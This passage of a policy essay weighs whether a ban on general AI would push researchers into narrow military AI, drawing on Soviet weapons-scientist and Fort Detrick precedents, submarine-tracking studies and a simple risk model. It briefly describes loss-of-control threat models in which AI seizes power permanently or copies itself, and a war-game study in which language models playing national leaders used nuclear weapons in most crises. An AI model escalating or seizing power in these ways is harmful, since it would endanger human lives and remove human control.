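Many of the researchers could not easily get security clearances. The United States normally grants them only to citizens, and its AI companies employ many people from China, India and Europe. Checks on those who do qualify can take months. If researchers lost jobs that their visas depended on, some might take their skills home, so a ban could strengthen another country's military AI even if no one planned it.

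The draft treaty would add another obstacle to hiring these researchers for military work. To verify the ban on research, American and Chinese officials could monitor where people who used to do restricted work are employed, and interview them with their home government watching. The treaty could also place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, including those whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. If a weapons laboratory hired a team from a frontier company, officials from its country's main rival might therefore ask to question them. Some laboratories would probably decide not to hire such researchers to avoid the scrutiny.

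Conscience and secrecy also affect where researchers go. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021) describes how patriotism and generous funding drew American microbiologists into germ-weapons research. They had to accept the ethical burden of an arms race and, because the work was secret, give up the professional rewards of publishing. AI researchers face much the same choice when they consider military work.

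In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop working on the Pentagon's Project Maven. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge in February 2025. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years but had much less effect on the programme. A ban would also remove an advantage the organisers had in 2018, when an AI engineer who resigned on principle could expect another good job within weeks.

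AI companies have moved closer to the armed forces since then. OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril in December 2024 to improve defences against drones. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They included OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and its former chief research officer, Bob McGrew, who had worked at Palantir before joining OpenAI. These examples show that companies and senior managers can move easily between AI and defence, but no reliable count seems to exist of the researchers who have done so.

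Most idled researchers would also have civilian job offers, some in the specialised research that the draft encourages and others from companies that still need engineers to run and adapt their old models.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left a far larger group of weapons experts short of work. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, gives an estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, not counting thousands of junior staff. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A second centre followed in Ukraine.

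The centres paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, compared with an average wage of about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. According to the National Academies, the usual estimate of a mid-level researcher's pay at the old institutes in the mid-1990s was $100 a month.

Even so, the programme reached only some of its target group and employed most of them part-time. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, between 9 and 22 percent of the estimated total. Three-quarters of them worked four and a half months or less on these projects, some only a few days. Auditors had no right to ask what they did the rest of the time. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal.

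American officials also had to check that the projects were really peaceful. They rejected one proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Anyone paying former AI researchers to do harmless work would face similar decisions.

The US Energy Department began its own programme in 1994, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) called for reassessing it. Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that more than half of the 6,450 scientists in the auditors' sample had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 15 percent were born in 1970 or later, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008), so they were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Programmes like this attract people who want the money, whether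 or not the sponsor is worried about them.

The National Research Council judged in *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) that the Moscow centre had helped international security by giving the scientists an alternative to weapons work. But officials at the centre told the Council that they had never aimed to stop all of them from working on weapons. An earlier audit found that some scientists with American grants had gone on helping weapons programmes in Russia and other countries, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, though nobody knows what share did so.

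This precedent probably understates how many idled researchers would move to military AI after a ban on general AI. Soviet scientists lost their work because their government ran out of money, so it could not hire many of them to build other weapons. Governments that signed an AI treaty might have growing military budgets.

Scher and colleagues cite Operation Paperclip, which brought German rocket engineers to the United States after 1945, as a precedent for keeping researchers under control by paying them well. But Wernher von Braun's team went on to build the Redstone ballistic missile for the US Army. A state that hired idle AI researchers to keep them from breaking the treaty might also put them to work on weapons.

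### Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff

Nixon's November 1969 decision to end the American germ-weapons programme is a closer parallel, because a wealthy government closed one kind of weapons research and left others open. GAO's *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs*, published in February 1972, describes what happened to the staff at two sites.

Fort Detrick in Maryland, the main laboratory, had 1,792 civilian employees in the programme when Nixon made his announcement. By December 1971, 570 were left, of whom 423 ran the buildings and other services. The remaining 147 worked in research, and the army planned to transfer them to its Surgeon General. Another 20 had gone to the Department of Agriculture, and most of the rest had retired, resigned or lost their jobs.

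Some staff moved to other military sites, which is the closest this case comes to displacement. In August 1971 the army transferred people to Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, and to Edgewood Arsenal, a centre for chemical weapons, which the United States had not given up. At most 405 people, or 23 percent of the original staff, could have moved, because Detrick had 975 employees that April and kept 570. The number was probably far smaller, since the army also released 347 people that August.

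Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the army had produced germ weapons, kept most of its staff of about 300 together. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a centre for testing the safety of food and drugs, and arranged to take all the scientists and technicians and most of the other staff. It had a definite plan and the money to start. Detrick was much bigger and cost about $6 million a year just to operate. The health department was interested in it but had no firm plan and worried about being associated with germ warfare. Detrick's scientists left while officials were still discussing the matter.

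In October 1971 Nixon celebrated Fort Detrick's conversion to cancer research, saying that scientists there were now saving life instead of destroying it (*Remarks Announcing the Conversion of Fort Detrick, Maryland*). By then most of the old scientific staff had left. DeVine's *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years* reports that the cancer centre opened in June 1972 with 21 employees and had 193 within three months.

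The difference between the two sites suggests that idle specialists go to whoever has a plan and a budget ready, and scatter within about two years if nobody does. In 1970 and 1971 the American military budget was shrinking and the armed forces had few openings for microbiologists. Defence ministries are now trying to expand narrow AI, so they could hire AI researchers as the FDA hired staff at Pine Bluff. If they had jobs waiting when a ban took effect, a larger share of researchers might move than did at Detrick.

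### State direction in the United States and China

The American government has more power over chips than over researchers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to put defence contracts first, which could give the Pentagon priority at a private data centre, but it doesn't let anyone order a researcher to take a job.

China's government can direct capital more readily, through state banks, state-backed investment funds and its ownership of the main weapons manufacturers. China also has universities with close ties to the arms industry, including the seven known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. The government could offer a laboratory's staff new funding, premises and a military project within weeks. Refusing would be risky for a Chinese company, and its employees seem very unlikely to protest as Google's did.

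That power has limits. Private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek do much of China's work on general AI, and their money is not part of the military budget. The state stopped assigning most graduates to jobs in the 1990s. Researchers can still move to civilian firms, go abroad if the authorities let them, or do the minimum on a project they dislike.

A larger share of idled researchers would probably move into military work in China than in the United States, and those moves would be harder for outsiders to observe. The draft treaty's interviews and employment checks might help, although their purpose is to catch illegal research. If American officials learned that most of a disbanded Chinese team now worked for a missile manufacturer, they would have evidence of displacement long before it appeared in any published budget, even though the move would be legal.

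## Would a race in narrow military AI be safer than a race to general AI?

If a ban on general AI pushed states towards autonomous weapons, hacking tools and surveillance, the result could still be better than a race to general AI. That depends mostly on how likely people are to lose control of general AI. A small added risk of nuclear war might be worth accepting to avoid a 10 percent chance of human extinction, but probably not to avoid a 0.01 percent chance.

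### Why a narrow race might be the lesser risk

The main argument that a narrow race would be safer is that people are more likely to keep control of narrow AI. Aguirre thinks a system that was autonomous, general and more intelligent than people would be inherently uncontrollable, because nobody could understand or predict it. He thinks AI tools pose "risks we can govern, like those of other powerful technologies". Scher and colleagues rank loss of control above misuse, because AI that pursued its own goals could take power permanently. It might then kill everyone to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of some other goal.

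A target recogniser can't do anything like this, because it only takes in an image and returns a label. It has no means of making plans or copying itself to another computer. The argument is weaker for hacking software that spreads by itself. Aguirre is describing tools that engineers have made controllable, so his reassurance doesn't apply to a weapon that an army rushed into service.

How far a failure spreads depends more on what a system is connected to than on how narrow it is. Some people would say that narrow systems fail locally, but neither text goes that far, and Scher and colleagues allow that tools could cause "unprecedented catastrophes". In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and the damage went no further. In 1983 Soviet warning computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided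 it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would have been much bigger. That software was as narrow as the Patriot's, but a mistake could have started a nuclear war.

States also have long experience of managing rivalry in weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the superpowers agreed to the ABM Treaty partly because they had come to see that mutual deterrence needed deliberate upkeep. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Cold War ideas about escalation should remain useful for AI if strategists apply them carefully.

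But much of that experience involved things inspectors could measure. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors told them apart with equipment that measured the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for determining what a drone's software will do. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest that leading states and companies could agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. That would help inspectors identify military systems, but it wouldn't show how dangerous they were.

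Finally, governments may accept a restriction on general AI more readily if they can still build narrow AI. Scher and colleagues exempt narrow AI and let countries keep their chips, partly to make their treaty politically viable. Aguirre says that AI tools could be a source of national power. Neither offers an arms race as an inducement, but military leaders who could keep their missile guidance and satellite-image analysis would have less reason to oppose a treaty. The deals that American presidents made with the Joint Chiefs support this argument, though they also show that military leaders may ask for more than they already have.

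### Could narrow AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

Nuclear deterrence works only if a country can retaliate after being attacked. Missiles on submarines and trucks are likely to survive a first strike because the enemy can't find them all. Narrow AI is suited to searching huge amounts of sensor data for faint signals, so a narrow race could make these missiles easier to find and weaken deterrence.

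In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn that new technologies could together allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and set off an arms race. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes a scenario in which swarms of uncrewed vessels find missile submarines and follow them on patrol.

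Recent technical studies are more reassuring about submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviews the technologies most often expected to expose them, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He finds that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens for submarines without emitting sound, would improve detection. The improvement would be gradual, and Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, studied Chinese, Russian and American submarines. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Both studies rely on public information, so they could miss a secret breakthrough.

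One reason for their confidence is that seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time. If a country has ten at sea and its enemy has an independent 90 percent chance of tracking each one, the enemy has only a 35 percent chance of tracking all ten (0.9<sup>10</sup>). According to Winter-Levy, a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

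Mobile launchers are more exposed. China shows its launchers in parades, which gives other countries pictures to train recognition software on. Suppose a launcher drives at 50 kilometres an hour and a nuclear warhead can destroy it by exploding within three kilometres. If 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the warhead's arrival, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,000 square kilometres, and the attacker needs about 70 warheads to cover it. If better tracking cuts the gap to ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 220 square kilometres and eight warheads may be enough.

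The defender can respond cheaply with decoys. If it adds ten that the software can't tell from the real launcher, the attacker needs 88 warheads again. Winter-Levy and his co-author, Nikita Lalwani, also mention putting netting over roads and driving launchers faster. Larger changes take much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is not due until 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. A sudden advance in tracking could therefore leave a dangerous gap before larger changes are ready, although decoys could close some of it.

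Fear of a first strike could also make governments more dangerous, even if the technology couldn't deliver one. James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks a planned attack is unlikely because nobody could test such a complicated operation in advance. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers might respond to better tracking by moving towards hair-trigger alert, which would make a false alarm more likely to start a war. MIRVs, which SALT I permitted, created a similar pressure to fire early, and tracking software could add to that pressure even if submarines could still hide.

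One alarming recent forecast is about general AI rather than narrow AI. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm a nuclear rival by the mid-2030s. It could afford thousands of radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors because AI would do most of the engineering and cut military costs tenfold. Narrow AI could help with parts of that work but probably couldn't replace most of the engineers, so a cap on general AI would remove much of the danger Pimpale describes.

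### Could automated forces escalate too fast to stop?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war". In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he compared it to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another so quickly that prices collapse before anyone can step in. Nobody can suspend a war the way a stock exchange can suspend trading. An army that kept people in charge of every decision might also lose to a faster enemy, so even reluctant commanders would feel pressure to automate.

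The recent war games on this subject mostly test general models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three commercial models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95 percent of the games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models faced no real consequences, and no government is known to have given a model authority to use nuclear weapons, so the percentage isn't a prediction of what would happen in a real crisis. The results are also weak evidence about narrow weapons. A ban on training new models wouldn't remove the danger of general models escalating a crisis, though, because armed forces could keep the models they already had.

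The historical evidence on narrow software is better. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Scharre explains that KGB officers earned credit for sending in reports, so they supplied it with worthless information. *Out of the Loop Again* says the program's bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. A modern program could process far more data, but engineers would still have no real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test it on.

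Some analysts want more automation because they fear that an enemy could destroy a country's leaders before those leaders could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to deal with this problem, and two American authors suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI version. AI could also help warning systems raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer attacks. But a machine able to retaliate without orders from leaders could act on a false alarm, with no one like Petrov to stop it.

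Scharre himself doesn't expect people to lose control of the battlefield for decades. American officers generally want to keep people involved, and the drones in Ukraine were still mostly under remote control when he spoke. He also describes ways AI could prevent wars. Drones have made the front line in Ukraine more static because neither side can gather troops for an attack without being seen, and satellite images helped the United States expose Russia's preparations before the 2022 invasion. These examples suggest that better surveillance could make conventional surprise attacks harder but nuclear forces less secure.

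### Attacks on civilian systems

Scharre expects armed forces to adopt AI fastest in cyber operations, because software can act there without vehicles or supply lines. He cites Conficker, a worm that infected computers around the world. People had to write each new version by hand, but malware that could change itself to avoid detection would be harder to stop, and perhaps harder for its makers to control.

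Cyber weapons can spread beyond their targets without general AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released malware called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread to the networks of shipping and drug companies around the world, and American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. A race in narrow military AI could produce more such weapons. Scher and colleagues expect that attackers would have the advantage for a period, even if defenders could eventually secure critical systems.

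But defenders can use AI too. Cyber operations are also a poor example of a danger that a ban on general AI would increase, because they depend heavily on better general models, which a race to general AI would keep supplying.

An attack on nuclear command networks would be the worst case. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) warns that replacing analogue equipment with digital is making American nuclear command faster but also opening it to new kinds of cyberattack. But attackers couldn't test their malware on the real network without risking a war, and the United States has more than 150 separate command and warning systems. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the crew to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Breaking a command network might delay retaliation, but to prevent it the attacker would still have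 to find the missiles.

### Surveillance at home

Surveillance is the danger that depends least on better general AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese local governments' purchases of face-recognition systems with records of protests. They found that unrest led officials to buy more of these systems, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also developed more software, some for commercial customers. The data come from before general models were widely useful, so they are direct evidence that narrow AI can strengthen rulers against their own people.

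A ban on general AI might increase these purchases if it helped face-recognition companies hire engineers. The ban would also require a good deal of surveillance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, and they propose limiting this through narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control. Those safeguards would be much harder to enforce in a one-party state than in a country with independent courts.

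They also reply that building superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They think that on the present path, between one and ten people might control it. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it's far away, a ban would bring more police surveillance for a much smaller benefit.

### Would a narrow race make the ban easier to break?

A country that keeps large data centres and teams of AI engineers could return to general AI quickly. Scher and colleagues admit this is a weakness of their plan. If governments scrapped their AI chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the draft lets governments keep both. Under the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 H100s could train a model using as much computation as GPT-4 required in about six days.

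That delay would be short mainly because the treaty would leave the chips in place for civilian use, with or without a narrow race. A narrow race could have more effect by preserving skills. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given general ability by a factor of three each year. If legal research on narrow systems, some of which also applied to general ones, kept cutting it by a factor of only 1.5 each year, then after five years a general model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as good as one that had once needed almost eight times as much.

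A narrow race would also add to distrust. The more classified AI projects each side had, the harder it would be for the other to believe that none was secretly working on general AI. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. In a tense rivalry, they might choose to abandon the treaty.

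Supporters of a ban can answer that armed forces with useful narrow systems would need general AI less and have less reason to break the treaty. They can also hope that inspections would build some trust over time. Even so, they should probably worry most that a ban could collapse after ten years and lead to a renewed race in general AI between states that were better armed and more suspicious of each other.

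### Safer than what?

A narrow race has a clear advantage over a race to general AI, because a general race would include most of the same military systems. *Against racing to AGI* points out that general AI research can contribute to narrow military AI. States in a general race would still build drones and tracking software, and would have better models to help them do it. Aguirre adds that major powers will respond if they think a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. A general race could therefore cause a war before anyone built general AI.

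Sarah Kreps gives a reason to prefer a race to general AI: she argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before general AI arrives, when states can't tell how far ahead their rivals are, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. A ban would prolong that period indefinitely, but inspectors would give each side much better information about the other's general AI than it has now. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. His argument seems stronger than Kreps's, since states in a fast race have good reason to keep their progress secret.

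A race in narrow military AI looks much worse than restraint in both narrow and general AI. It would bring more pressure on nuclear forces, more malware and more surveillance, and would give states little extra protection against losing control of general AI. But this comparison matters only if states would accept restraint in both.

A ban on general AI is responsible only for the dangers it adds. Scharre told the Carnegie Council around 2024 that independent estimates put AI at about 1 percent of the American military budget, too little to call an arms race. In the Pentagon's 2027 request, AI and its networks made up about 4 percent of the total, with no ban in prospect, though the two figures may cover different things. Digital nuclear command systems and Chinese face recognition also predate any restriction. If a ban led a state to deploy a new submarine-tracking network in 2032 instead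 of 2035, the ban would be responsible only for the three extra years of danger.

### How likely is loss of control?

Estimates of the risk from general AI vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That same year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 10 to 25 percent, though his estimate covered anything going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which could include misuse. Other researchers think loss of control is very unlikely.

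A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a general race ends in loss of control, and *e* the share of that chance that a ban would remove. Let *d* be the extra chance of nuclear war caused by displacement, and *w* the harm of such a war as a fraction of the harm from losing control. The ban makes the world safer if

*e* × *p* > *d* × *w*.

The table compares two invented cases. In the favourable case, the ban halves the risk of losing control but adds one percentage point to the risk of a war half as harmful as losing control. In the unfavourable case, the ban soon collapses and removes only a fifth of the risk of losing control, and it adds five percentage points to the risk of a war as harmful as losing control.

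| Chance of losing control in a general race | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | General race safer | General race safer |
| 1% | Equal | General race safer |
| 10% | Ban safer | General race safer |
| 25% | Ban safer | Equal |
| 50% | Ban safer | Ban safer |

The favourable case is probably more accurate about the risk of war. An increase of five percentage points seems too high, because the submarine studies find little immediate danger and states would build much of the same military AI without a ban. A ban could reduce the total risk of war by preventing the kind of strike Pimpale describes. If it did, *d* would be negative and the ban would be safer at any value of *p*. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would also choose a much lower *w* than either case uses, because survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild but nobody could recover from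 extinction. The value of *e* is more uncertain, because nobody knows how long a ban would last.

The same model can test whether negotiators should also insist on limiting narrow military AI. At a 10 percent chance of losing control, the ban in the favourable case gains 5 points and loses half a point to displacement, for a net gain of 4.5. A broader treaty that prevented all displacement would gain the full 5. If the two were otherwise equally effective, the broader treaty would be the better choice only if it was at least 90 percent as likely to come into force. This threshold would be lower if the treaty also reduced the military AI that states are already building, but armed forces would then have more reason to oppose it.
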